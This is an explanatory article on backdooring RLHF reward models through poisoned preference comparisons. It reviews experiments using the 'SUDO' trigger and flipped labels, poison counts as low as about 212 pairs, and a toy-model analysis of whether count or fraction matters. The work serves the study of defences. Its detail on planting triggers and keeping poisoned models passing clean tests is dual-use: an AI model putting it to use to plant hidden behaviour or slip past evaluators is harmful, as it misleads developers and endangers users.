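# How Many Poisoned Comparisons It Takes to Backdoor a Reward Model

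## Reward models, poisoned comparisons and how a backdoor is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number estimating how highly a person would rate the response. Developers of chat assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that relies on people's judgements where no answer key exists. Many people contribute these judgements, and any of them can distort the scores by deliberately giving wrong judgements, which security researchers call data poisoning. If the distortion appears only when the prompt contains a particular string or feature, called the trigger, it is a backdoor. How worried a developer should be depends on how many poisoned judgements a backdoor takes and whether that number grows with the size of the dataset.

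Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, divide RLHF into four stages. First, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example prompts and responses teaches a pretrained language model to hold a conversation. Second, the model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and a person marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the mark together form a preference pair, or comparison. Third, the developer trains the reward model on these pairs. Fourth, a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that the reward model gives its responses high scores. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

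### How pairs become scores

Write r⁺ for the reward of the preferred response and r⁻ for the reward of the other one. The difference r⁺ − r⁻ is the margin. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the margin into a probability that a person prefers the first response:

P = σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset:

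loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the preferred response 1.2 and the other 0.2. The margin is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 3, the loss falls to 0.05. With equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Swapping the label makes the response scored 0.2 the recorded winner. The margin becomes −1, the loss rises to 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

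The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. The textbook also says that developers usually train a reward model for a single epoch, one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. In that case, the model trains on each poisoned pair exactly once.

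### The trigger and the flipped label

Rando and Tramèr built their poisoned pairs from a public dataset in which annotators had marked the less harmful of two responses. For a random subset, they added the word "SUDO" to the end of the prompt and swapped the labels, leaving the responses unchanged. Most later studies of reward-model backdoors use this method or a similar one.

An unusual trigger word lets flipped labels be learned with little conflict, because the honest pairs do not contain the word. A flipped label on an ordinary prompt contradicts the honest labels on similar prompts, which outnumber it. When the trigger is used, the reward model can lower its loss on both the honest and the poisoned pairs by learning the normal ordering in general and the reverse ordering when the word is present.

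That is also what the attacker wants. For a prompt x, a trigger t, a preferred response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the two aims are:

- without the trigger, r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻), as in an honest model;
- with the trigger, r(x + t, y⁺) < r(x + t, y⁻).

The normal judgement matters to the attacker because developers test reward models on ordinary prompts and have no reason to look further if a model passes.

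*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) instead hides the trigger in one of the responses. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, use no trigger. Their attacker flips selected labels to move particular outcomes up or down the ranking for everybody. In their most extreme case, poisoning 0.3% of the data was enough for 100% success, but success there means moving chosen targets, so the result is only weak evidence of how much data is needed for a reversal that must hold for any prompt containing a trigger.

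Rando and Tramèr assume that a hired annotator supplies the poisoned pairs. In the collection procedure they copy, the same person writes the prompt and ranks the responses, and so can plant both the trigger and the false label. This attacker cannot write the responses, only choose between two that the model has produced. They note that the attack would be harder if one annotator wrote the prompt and another ranked the responses. Wu and colleagues list fake accounts, malware on users' devices and bribed crowdworkers as other possible routes. They also point out that preferences have no gold standard, so a reviewer who finds an odd label cannot tell malice from an unusual opinion. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, add that developers often take preference data from third parties whose integrity they cannot fully verify, so a contributor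 to a public dataset could also be the attacker. When a product learns from its users' ratings, a user could be the attacker too. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) is an ordinary user with no special access who works through the feedback function.

### Counting the poison

The poison count, k, is the number of poisoned examples. The dataset size, N, is the total number of training examples, and the poison fraction is k divided by N. Rando and Tramèr's largest poison count was 4,253 pairs, or 10% of the dataset, so N was about 42,500.

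Papers calculate poisoning fractions with different denominators, a problem that counts of poisoned examples avoid. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 2% of their refusal examples gave a fine-tuned model a working backdoor. That was 90 of 4,500 refusal examples, or 0.37% of the full SFT set of 24,500. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives its pretraining fractions as shares of tokens, the word fragments a model reads, rather than shares of documents.

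### Accuracy with and without the trigger

Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test pairs in which the reward model scores the human-preferred response higher. Triggered accuracy is the same share with the trigger added to the prompts, so a low value means the backdoor works. Rando and Tramèr measured both on about 2,200 test pairs. Their unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter reward model had 73.1% clean accuracy and 73.3% triggered accuracy, so the trigger had almost no effect without poisoning. At a poison fraction of 10%, clean accuracy was 74.1% and triggered accuracy was 27.2%.

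It would be easy to read 27.2% as an attack that fails about a quarter of the time. It is close to a complete reversal. A reward model with 74% clean accuracy disagrees with the human label on the other 26% of pairs. If the trigger reverses every judgement, the 74% become wrong and the 26% become right, so

triggered accuracy under perfect reversal = 100 − clean accuracy

For this model that gives 25.9%. The sampling error on 2,200 pairs is about one percentage point, so the remaining gap of 1.3 points could be chance. A more accurate reward model would have a lower floor, but 73% accuracy was already about as good as the best results on this dataset, whose annotators often disagree.

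A model could fall below the floor, which is 100 minus its clean accuracy, if the trigger reversed its correct judgements and left its mistakes alone. Training on flipped labels does little to encourage this, since predicting the reverse of a noisy human label is exactly as hard as predicting the label. No poisoned model in Rando and Tramèr's tables, of either size, fell below its floor. At 50% accuracy the trigger has only scrambled the model's judgement, and anything lower is the start of a reversal. With a poison fraction of 0.5%, they report an accuracy of 42.5%, against a clean accuracy of 74.5%. This is a partial success, since accuracy dropped by 32 points and a perfect reversal would have lowered it by 49.

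*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) avoids the floor by using a measure that can reach 100%. It re-tests the 10%-poisoned model, keeps only the pairs that the model judges correctly without the trigger (73.9% of the total), and finds that the trigger reverses 92.5% of these. This is consistent with the 27.2% triggered accuracy in the original test. If 7.5% of the initially correct pairs are still judged correctly with the trigger, they contribute about 5.5 points, so most of the 27.2% comes from former mistakes that the trigger reversed into correct answers.

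Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so a shift from 0.1 to −0.1 counts the same as one from 3 to −3. Rando and Tramèr therefore also plotted each test pair's margin without the trigger against its margin with it. In clean models the two rise together. As the poison fraction grows, the relationship turns negative and then tightens, until the model most strongly reverses the pairs it judged most confidently without the trigger. This matters for the next stage of training because PPO uses the reward model's scores, not its accuracy.

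### When does a backdoor count as working?

The usual measure of a backdoor in a language model is the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Studies that report it sometimes also report a "clean accuracy", but the term means something different for reward models. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiments, it is the share of untriggered outputs in which the model behaves normally, which can reach 100%. For a reward model, it is accuracy on human preference data, which peaks between 70% and 80%.

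The poison budget is the smallest count or fraction at which a study reports that its backdoor works, so it depends on the study's threshold for success. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors in models that call software tools, requires an attack success rate of at least 90%. Rando and Tramèr set no such threshold for the reward model. They describe a poisoning rate of 0.5% as enough to break it, but triggered accuracy keeps falling until about 5%. Requiring a near-complete reversal would therefore give a budget roughly ten times larger.

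Attack success also depends on which examples happen to be poisoned. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports success rates from 3% to 80% after fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three backdoor settings, changing only which examples from the candidate pool carried the poison. The clean data, trigger, target behaviour and poison count were fixed. The spread may differ for reward models, but Rando and Tramèr's tables give one accuracy per setting with no spread over repeated draws, so a small difference between two of their rows deserves little weight.

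### Fraction or count

Suppose that 212 poisoned pairs, 0.5% of Rando and Tramèr's data, are enough to get the effect an attacker wants. For a company with a dataset ten times as large, there are two simple possibilities. The attacker needs ten times as many pairs if the effect depends on the fraction of pairs poisoned, or the same 212 if it depends on the count.

| Dataset size N | Pairs needed if the fraction matters | Pairs needed if the count matters | Fraction that 212 pairs make up |
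|---|---|---|---|
| 42,500 | 212 | 212 | 0.5% |
| 425,000 | about 2,100 | 212 | 0.05% |
| 4,250,000 | about 21,000 | 212 | 0.005% |

The required number of poisoned comparisons may grow with the dataset, but more slowly. If that number is proportional to N^α, where N is the dataset size, then α = 1 is the fraction hypothesis, α = 0 is the count hypothesis, and values in between describe this slower growth.

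Who poses a threat depends on whether a backdoor requires a fixed fraction of the data or a fixed number of poisoned pairs. An annotator who labels 0.5% of the data keeps that share however large the project grows, and would succeed under either hypothesis. Someone who slips 212 pairs into a public collection threatens large datasets only if the count matters. Collecting more clean data helps a developer only under the fraction hypothesis, where it dilutes the poison. Before 2025, most discussion of poisoning in pretraining assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents sufficed at every model and dataset size they tried, which is the reason to take the count hypothesis seriously.

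The common experiment with preference data is to poison increasing shares of a single dataset, but this cannot show whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs or their fraction. With N fixed at 42,500, raising the fraction from 0.5% to 10% also raises k from 212 to 4,253, so plotting triggered accuracy against either one gives the same curve with a different scale on the axis. The clean data also shrinks, from about 42,300 pairs to 38,300, because poisoned pairs replace clean ones. Souly and colleagues criticize earlier studies of post-training, including Rando and Tramèr's, for never examining how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr did vary the poisoned share, but only at one dataset size, so their results cannot separate the effect of the count from that of the fraction.

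To separate the two, an experimenter has to vary k and N independently. *SilentCall* does this for fine-tuning, with 161 training runs that combine 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples with 795 to 3,181 benign ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. This suggests the count matters more than the fraction, though the benign data varied only fourfold and the task did not involve preferences. Even in this kind of design, a larger dataset also means more training steps if training runs for one epoch at a fixed batch size.

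### The reward model's budget and the policy's budget

A reward model can reverse its scores perfectly while the policy trained on it behaves well. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to backdoor Rando and Tramèr's reward model, but their policies showed the backdoor only from about 5%. Sanderson and colleagues, who judged the policy's outputs by hand, got no meaningful attack success from poisoning the reward model alone, even at 5%. The attacker doesn't choose the responses during PPO, so the policy has to produce the planted behaviour itself before the reward model can reinforce it.

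Training without a reward model does not entirely close the gap between preferring a planted response and generating it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two language models underwent DPO training with 10% of the pairs poisoned. They learned to favour the planted response on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts. The paper's tentative explanation is that DPO raises the probability of one response relative to another and does not directly make the planted one likely.

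For a developer who runs the whole of RLHF, the relevant poisoning budget is the one needed to backdoor the policy. A developer who uses a reward model on its own, to pick the best of several candidate responses, is exposed at the lower budget needed to backdoor the reward model, because no second stage of training follows.

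## Experiments that raise the poisoned share of one preference dataset

The main evidence on how much poisoned data it takes to backdoor a reward model comes from Rando and Tramèr. They trained reward models on one preference dataset, raising the share of poisoned pairs each time, and measured how far the trigger reversed each model's rankings.

### Training and poisoning

The reward models started as the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, Meta's family of pretrained language models. A 13-billion-parameter version gave a similar curve. The comparisons came from Anthropic's public dataset, which has two parts. Annotators marked the more helpful of two responses in helpful-base and the less harmful one in harmless-base. Rando and Tramèr first fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on the preferred responses from both parts. They then added a layer that outputs a single score and trained the model on the roughly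 42,500 pairs in harmless-base, the only part they poisoned.

Rando and Tramèr also poisoned the fine-tuning data, so before reward training began, the model had already been trained to write the more harmful response to each poisoned prompt with the trigger in place. They did this for simplicity and state that the attack also works when the fine-tuning data is clean, but they give no separate figures for that case. Their numbers therefore apply to an attacker who can poison both stages, and an attacker who can poison only the comparisons might need more pairs.

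The experiments poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 10% of the dataset. The paper gives counts for the smallest and largest shares, 212 and 4,253 pairs, and the rest can be calculated from the dataset size. In one place the text prints the smallest share as "0.05% (N=212)". This is a misprint, since 212 of 42,500 pairs is 0.5%, the figure the paper gives everywhere else. A share of 0.05% would be 21 pairs, so quoting it understates the amount of poisoned data in the experiment by a factor of ten.

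They tested every model on the same 2,200 or so pairs.

### Accuracy at each dose

The table gives the results for the 7B model with randomly chosen poisoned pairs. The last column, the reversal achieved, is the accuracy lost to the trigger as a percentage of the loss that a perfect reversal would cause:

reversal achieved = (clean accuracy − triggered accuracy) / (2 × clean accuracy − 100)

| Poison fraction | Poisoned pairs | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy | Reversal achieved |
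|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 65% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 66% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 74% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 91% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 95% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 97% |

Most of the effect came from the smallest dose, 212 poisoned pairs. At that dose, the trigger led the model to give the higher score to the response that annotators had rejected in 57.5% of test pairs, up from 26.7% without poison. The next 1,900 pairs raised that share by another 14 points, about a twentieth of the effect per pair, and the 2,100 after that raised it by one point.

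Doubling the number of poisoned pairs from 212 to 425 barely changed accuracy, but accuracy then fell by eight points as the poisoned share rose from 3% to 4%. A smooth underlying curve would not look like this, and the test set's sampling error, about one point, is too small to explain it. The more likely cause is variation between training runs.

The reported accuracy at a poison fraction of 0.5% varies slightly. The paper's introduction gives a drop from 75% to 44%, which matches the average of the two model sizes. The results section rounds the lower figure to "approximately 40%", as does Rando and Tramèr's web summary for a general audience. The measured value for the 7B model is 42.5%.

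Poisoning did not measurably reduce accuracy on ordinary prompts at any dose, even at 10%, where poisoned pairs replaced a tenth of the honest ones. All six poisoned models scored slightly higher than the unpoisoned one, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The last column of the table measures lost accuracy, which is close to, but not the same as, the share of judgements that the trigger reverses. The two would be equal if the trigger were as likely to reverse a mistake as a correct judgement. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* re-tested the 10% model and found that the trigger reversed 92.5% of the correct judgements. Triggered accuracy was 27.2%, so the trigger must also have reversed about 83% of the mistakes. In total, it reversed about 90% of all judgements, compared with 97% in the table. The trigger may reverse a smaller share of mistakes because the model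 is usually less sure of them, and a margin that starts near zero can easily end up on either side of zero.

### What the margins add

Accuracy can barely fall further once nearly every judgement has flipped, though the margins can keep changing. Raising the poisoned share from 5% to 10% lowered accuracy by one point, and it could have fallen only about one point more.

Take four test pairs on which a model without the trigger has margins of 2.0, 1.0, 0.3 and −0.2. It gets three right and one wrong. Now add the trigger and compare two possible outcomes:

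- Model A has margins of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.1.
- Model B has margins of −2.0, −1.0, −0.3 and 0.2.

Models A and B both have a clean accuracy of 75% and a triggered accuracy of 25%, which is a perfect reversal by this measure. But on the first pair, model A scores the harmful response only 0.1 points above the harmless one, while model B scores it 2 points above. If a policy were trained on these scores, model B would reward the harmful response far more strongly. On a plot of triggered margin against clean margin, model B's points lie on a straight line with a negative slope, while three of model A's four points have the same triggered margin.

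Rando and Tramèr found that their margin plots moved towards model B's pattern as the poisoned share grew. In their view, this partly explains why adding poison helps the policy learn the backdoor. More poisoned pairs make the reward model more confident in its reversed judgements and expose the policy to more triggered prompts during PPO.

Rando and Tramèr normalised both axes of their plots, so the plots show how closely the triggered margins mirror the clean ones, but not their size. A model whose triggered margins were all a twentieth of model B's would produce the same plot.

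### Random, most harmful or single-topic pairs

Choosing which pairs to poison at random seems inefficient. When the annotator's label disagrees with the model's own ranking of the two responses by harmfulness, flipping the label teaches the model to prefer the harmless response when the trigger is present. A clean model disagrees with the label on roughly a quarter of test pairs. If the training data is similar, about 55 of the 212 poisoned pairs at the lowest dose worked against the attacker.

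Rando and Tramèr also tested, on the 7B model, two other ways of choosing which pairs to poison. Their "oracle" attacker poisoned the pairs with the largest gap in harmfulness between the two responses, according to a reward model trained on the original clean data. Their "narrow" attacker poisoned only conversations about one harmful topic, murder. The test set was the same in every case and covered all topics.

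| Poison fraction | Random pairs | Most harmful pairs first | One topic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 26.9% | no run |

*Triggered accuracy of the 7B reward model. Lower values mean a stronger backdoor.*

They conclude that both alternatives perform about as well as random poisoning. That is true at 4% and above, where all three strategies are close to the floor. Below 4%, the strategies differ widely, and their ranking changes with the poisoned share. At 0.5%, random selection gave the strongest backdoor and the single-topic attack the weakest, with 41% of the possible reversal against 65%. At 1%, the single-topic attack was the strongest. At 3%, random selection was the weakest by at least eight points.

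The simpler explanation for these gaps is that results vary a lot between runs at low doses, and that this variation disappears near the floor because there is little room left to vary. Each gap could instead have its own cause. Murder conversations, for example, might generalise badly to other topics when there are only 212 of them and better when there are 425. But a real advantage for one strategy should not come and go as the dose rises. If the gaps do come from variation between runs, the table does not show that careful selection lets an attacker use fewer poisoned comparisons, though it can't rule out a modest reduction.

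At a poisoned share of 3%, the random 7B run achieved 74% of the possible reversal, while the oracle, single-topic and 13B runs achieved between 89% and 95%. If the random 7B run's result was low by chance, a near-complete reversal may need about 1,300 pairs rather than the 1,700 to 2,100 that the first table suggests.

In the single-topic experiment at 5% poisoning, every poisoned pair was about murder, yet the trigger reversed the reward model's judgements almost perfectly across the whole test set. With enough examples, the model seems to have learned a general rule to reverse its ranking when the trigger is present, rather than a preference for harmful answers on one topic.

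### The gap below 212 pairs

The smallest poisoned run used 212 pairs, or 0.5% of the dataset, and the backdoor had already taken effect. So 0.5% is an upper bound on the poisoned share needed for a partial reversal. The minimum needed to push triggered accuracy below 50%, for example, could be 200 pairs or 20.

The number of pairs needed to push accuracy below 50% depends on the shape of the curve between zero and 212, where there are no measurements. A straight line from 73.3% to 42.5% crosses 50% at about 160 pairs. The later part of the curve shows strongly diminishing returns, and if the same holds at the start, the crossing comes earlier. But backdoors can also have thresholds. In *SilentCall*'s tool-calling experiments, poisoned examples had no effect until there were several hundred of them. If reward models behave that way, accuracy could stay near 73% for the first 100 or 150 pairs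 and then drop sharply.

The 212 pairs are 0.5% of this dataset, and their similarity in number to the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient in pretraining is a coincidence. If harmless-base had held 200,000 pairs, the smallest dose in the same design would have been 1,000 pairs. Because the experiment used only one dataset size, it cannot separate the effect of the count from that of the fraction.

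The other weakness is that Rando and Tramèr report no repeated runs. This matters little for the finding that a few hundred poisoned pairs can push a reward model's accuracy below chance, because all three strategies and both model sizes lost at least 20 points of accuracy at 0.5% poisoning, far more than they differed from one another. The results are mixed on whether that dose truly reverses the model's preferences, since the single-topic model's accuracy stayed above 50%.

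Training the same 7B model with 10, 25, 50 and 100 poisoned pairs, several times each with a new random selection, would fill most of these gaps and take little compute. It would show how many pairs it takes for the backdoor to appear and how much the result depends on which pairs are selected.

### Other poisoned reward models

*BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment, used a much simpler task. It used IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, as a stand-in for human preferences. The reward model was DistilBERT, a small language model, and the trigger was the string "cf". At a single poison rate of 10%, the attack success rate was 97.23%, and clean accuracy was 92.47%, compared with 92.72% without the attack.

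This shows that a reward model can carry a backdoor, but it is very little evidence of how many poisoned comparisons that takes. Shi and colleagues tried no rate below 10% and give no poison count. If the 10% refers to all 50,000 reviews, the count would be 5,000, more than Rando and Tramèr's largest. Shi and colleagues also assume a different attacker, a supplier who trains the reward model and publishes it for others to use. Such a supplier controls the whole dataset and has no reason to limit the amount of poison. The task is also easier. People disagree far less about sentiment labels than about judgements of harm, as the gap between 92% and 74% clean accuracy suggests, and a model may learn a clean signal and its exception from fewer examples.

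In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used LLaMA-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 330,000 comparisons with harmlessness labels. Their attacker changes only the labels, so the trigger has to be something that prompts already contain, and they chose the word "How". The planted behaviour is a preference for longer responses, which would raise costs for customers who pay by the token. They flipped 5% of the labels, about 16,500 pairs if the share refers to the whole dataset.

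On test prompts with "How", the unpoisoned reward model preferred the longer response in 32.9% of pairs. Flipping randomly chosen suitable pairs raised this share to 58.6%, and choosing the pairs more carefully raised it to 64.8%. On prompts without the word, the share barely changed, from 43.6% to about 44%, so the backdoor was specific to its trigger but far from complete. Accuracy at recognising the safer response also fell on "How" prompts, from 71.0% to 62.7% with random flips and 60.2% with the more carefully selected ones.

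So 16,500 poisoned pairs had a weaker effect here than 212 pairs had in the other experiment. The comparison is loose because the measures differ, but the gap may come from how common each trigger is in honest prompts. "SUDO" occurs in none, so every pair that contained it carried the attacker's label. "How" occurs in up to just under a quarter of prompts, according to Wang and colleagues. Even with 5% of the whole dataset poisoned, honest "How" pairs could outnumber the poisoned ones by almost four to one, and they trained the model in the opposite direction. The poisoned share of the whole dataset doesn't reflect this, because the honest pairs that compete with the poison are those that share its trigger.

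Choosing which comparisons to poison helped Wang and colleagues by about six points, but Rando and Tramèr found no consistent benefit. Each setting again has one figure, so the gain could be partly chance. Wang and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 1% to 20%, but in those tests they used no trigger and scored the trained policy, so the results don't provide a second dose-response curve for a backdoored reward model.

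They also trained the reward model for two epochs, the default in the public Safe-RLHF codebase. Rando and Tramèr built their experiments on the same code. If they kept the default, their reward model trained on each of the 212 pairs twice, and an attacker might need somewhat more poison to get the same result against a developer who trains for one epoch.

### Re-testing the released model

Rando and Tramèr published their poisoned models, and participants in a later competition searched such models for backdoors. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* re-tested the 7B reward model trained with 10% poisoned comparisons. On 2,312 harmless-base test pairs, the model's clean accuracy was 73.9%, close to the original 74.1%. The re-test checks the original measurement, but because it involved no new training, it doesn't show whether a new poisoned model would give the same result.

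The study also attacked the same model in two ways that need no poisoning. Rewriting both responses in up to 15 rounds, targeting the words that most influenced the score, reversed 30.7% of the correct rankings. Appending a warning to the better response and praise to the worse one reversed 26.6%. By comparison, the single trigger word reversed 92.5% without any change to the responses.

The backdoor also affected judgements unrelated to the poisoned data. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Although the model was trained to score harmlessness, without the trigger it ranked a truthful answer above a false one in 63.6% of TruthfulQA pairs. Adding the trigger flipped 96.9% of those correct rankings. As in the single-topic result, the model seems to have learned to reverse its rankings in general.

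How far the result carries over to current reward models is less clear. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests reward models on skills such as factuality, mathematics and following instructions, Rando and Tramèr's poisoned model scored 41.8%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong recent reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, scored 87.0%. On harmless-base, the poisoned model scored higher, at 73.9% compared with 61.9% for Skywork. The poisoned model is specialized, since it was trained on one modest dataset with noisy labels. Neither study tested whether a general reward model trained on far more comparisons would reverse as easily after 212 poisoned pairs.

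### Sweeps that skip the reward model

Newer work often trains the policy directly on poisoned pairs with DPO. These experiments measure the policy's attack success rate, which does not translate into triggered accuracy, but they show how a preference-trained model responds as the poisoned share rises.

The closest replication, *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reused harmless-base and the "SUDO" trigger with a wider range of language models. It poisoned only pairs whose prompts had violent intent, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the responses were harmful. It tested poisoning rates of 1% and 10%, roughly 425 and 4,250 pairs.

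| Model trained with DPO | Success at 1% poison | Success at 10% poison | Harmful responses to normal prompts (1% / 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 45.0% | 81.2% | 12.0% / 17.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 67.5% | 68.0% | 22.7% / 26.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | 87.4% | 23.5% / 28.0% |

The last column matters because these models sometimes respond harmfully without any trigger, so some of the apparent success is not due to the backdoor. Even after allowing for that, 1% poison had a large effect on all three. The gain from ten times more poison ranged from almost nothing for Gemma-2B to 36 points for OPT-1.3B. The three curves differed considerably despite the same dataset, trigger and poisoned shares, so Rando and Tramèr's curve for one family of models may not apply to others.

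*AdvBDGen* (2024) covers the range in between. With one constant trigger and DPO, attack success was 50% at a poisoned share of 1%, 58% at 3%, 61% at 4% and 63% at 5%. Raising the share fivefold added only 13 points, with the same early gains and diminishing returns as in the reward-model data. Here too, the attack worked at every share tested, so the lowest share is only an upper bound on the share an attack needs.

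In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, by contrast, 10% poison produced an attack success rate of only 30% in a Pythia model and 7% in a Qwen model. The trigger was the subject of artificial intelligence, and the planted behaviour was an unsolicited negative opinion. The training was also lighter, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, for a single epoch. The study cannot show which of these differences weakened the attack. Across these DPO experiments, a poison fraction of 10% gave success rates from 7% to 87%, so the fraction alone is a poor guide to whether a backdoor will work.

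## What the pairwise training loss predicts about fraction and count

The training loss predicts whether a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned comparisons or a fixed share of them. A toy reward model with two parameters is simple enough to work this out by hand. The toy model is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any real system.

### A reward model with two parameters

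Suppose every pair contains one better and one worse response. The reward model scores the better response a points higher on ordinary prompts and a + b points higher on triggered prompts. A clean model has b = 0. The backdoor works once a + b falls below zero.

The parameter b represents a change in how the model ranks the two responses when the trigger is present. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it cannot train the model to raise or lower both scores together in response to the trigger.

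The losses on the two kinds of pair are:

- clean pair without the trigger: −log σ(a)
- poisoned pair, with the trigger and the wrong winner: −log σ(−(a + b))

The clean loss does not contain b, so only poisoned pairs change b, no matter how many clean pairs a developer collects. The slope of the poisoned loss with respect to b is σ(a + b), so a training step of size s lowers b by s × σ(a + b).

Poisoned pairs lower a by the same amount, but the far more numerous clean pairs push it back up, so a can stay at its clean value, m₀. Clean data therefore preserves the model's ordinary judgement but doesn't protect against the backdoor. *SilentCall* reports the same effect in tool-calling models, where benign examples kept the backdoor conditional on its trigger.

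Write m for the triggered margin, a + b. It starts at m₀ and falls by s × σ(m) with each poisoned pair. The number of pairs that brings it to zero is

k = (1/s) ∫₀^m₀ dm / σ(m) = (m₀ + 1 − e^(−m₀)) / s

If labels agree with the better response 73% of the time, the loss on identical clean pairs is lowest where σ(a) = 0.73, which gives m₀ ≈ 1. The formula, which does not include the dataset size N, then gives k ≈ 1.6/s, or about 160 pairs at s = 0.01.

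The toy model's 160 pairs is close to the 212 in Rando and Tramèr's smallest experiment only because s = 0.01 was chosen for convenience. With s = 0.001, the model needs 1,600 pairs. Its useful prediction is that the count, whatever its value, stays the same as N grows.

This result assumes that training makes one pass through the data, there is no weight decay (a standard penalty that shrinks parameters towards zero), all pairs are identical, and every poisoned label is wrong. The last assumption is easy to relax. When an attacker flips the labels of randomly chosen pairs, as Rando and Tramèr did, about 27% of the flipped labels mark the better response as preferred. The average pull per pair drops from σ(m) to σ(m) − 0.27, and reversal takes about 3.0/s pairs, or 300 instead of 160. After that, the margin approaches −1, the clean margin with its sign reversed, but never passes it.

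### A trigger that honest prompts also contain

Things change if the trigger sometimes turns up in honest prompts. Let a share f of the clean prompts contain it naturally, with correct labels. Each of these fN pairs raises the triggered margin by s × (1 − σ(m)), while each of the k poisoned pairs lowers it by s × σ(m). If training runs until the two forces balance, then

k × σ(m) = fN × (1 − σ(m)), so m = ln(fN / k)

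The margin settles at +0.69 when there are half as many poisoned pairs as honest trigger-bearing pairs, at zero when the numbers are equal, and at −0.69 when there are twice as many poisoned pairs. It becomes negative only when the number of poisoned pairs, k, exceeds the number of honest trigger-bearing pairs, fN.

For a trigger found in 1% of clean prompts, that means more than 425 poisoned pairs when N = 42,500 and more than 4,250 when N = 425,000. So the fraction hypothesis is right for this trigger, but the relevant fraction is the poisoned share of the pairs that contain the trigger, which has to exceed one half. The poisoned share of the whole dataset matters only because f relates it to this fraction.

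Real training usually stops before the forces balance. Solving the toy model numerically for a single pass, with s = 0.01 and the poisoned and honest pairs evenly mixed, gives these counts:

| Share of clean prompts with the trigger | N = 42,500 | N = 425,000 | N = 4,250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.01% | 170 | 190 | 480 |
| 0.1% | 190 | 480 | 4,250 |
| 1% | 480 | 4,250 | 42,500 |

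*Poisoned pairs needed to bring the triggered margin to zero in the toy model.*

The second row matters most for interpreting experiments. Between 42,500 and 425,000 pairs, the requirement rises only from 170 to 190, which would look constant in any real experiment. It reaches 480 after another tenfold increase in N, then grows almost in proportion to N. A constant count over one range of dataset sizes is therefore compatible with a fixed fraction at larger sizes. Souly and colleagues found a near-constant count in pretraining, as the top row would predict. The weak backdoor in *RLHFPoison*, whose trigger was the common word "How", loosely fits the bottom row.

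fN can overstate the safety margin because honest labels are noisy too. If only 73% of the honest trigger-bearing labels favour the better response, the other 27% favour the worse one, as the poisoned labels do. Correct honest labels then outnumber wrong ones by only 0.46 × fN, which is the margin that consistently wrong poisoned labels have to overcome. With f = 1% and N = 42,500, the threshold falls from 425 pairs to about 195. It returns to 425 if the poisoned labels are as noisy as the honest ones.

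### Directions that clean data leaves empty

The toy model's constant count comes from b being a parameter that clean data never touches. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a general version of this for classifiers. They assume that some feature is always zero in clean data and that the trigger switches it on. A learner that fits its training set perfectly then acquires the backdoor from a number of poisoned examples on the order of

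(1 / ε) × (VC + log(1/δ))

Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, δ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and VC is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. The formula does not include the size of the clean dataset, so the poisoned fraction can be vanishingly small as long as the number of poisoned examples is large enough.

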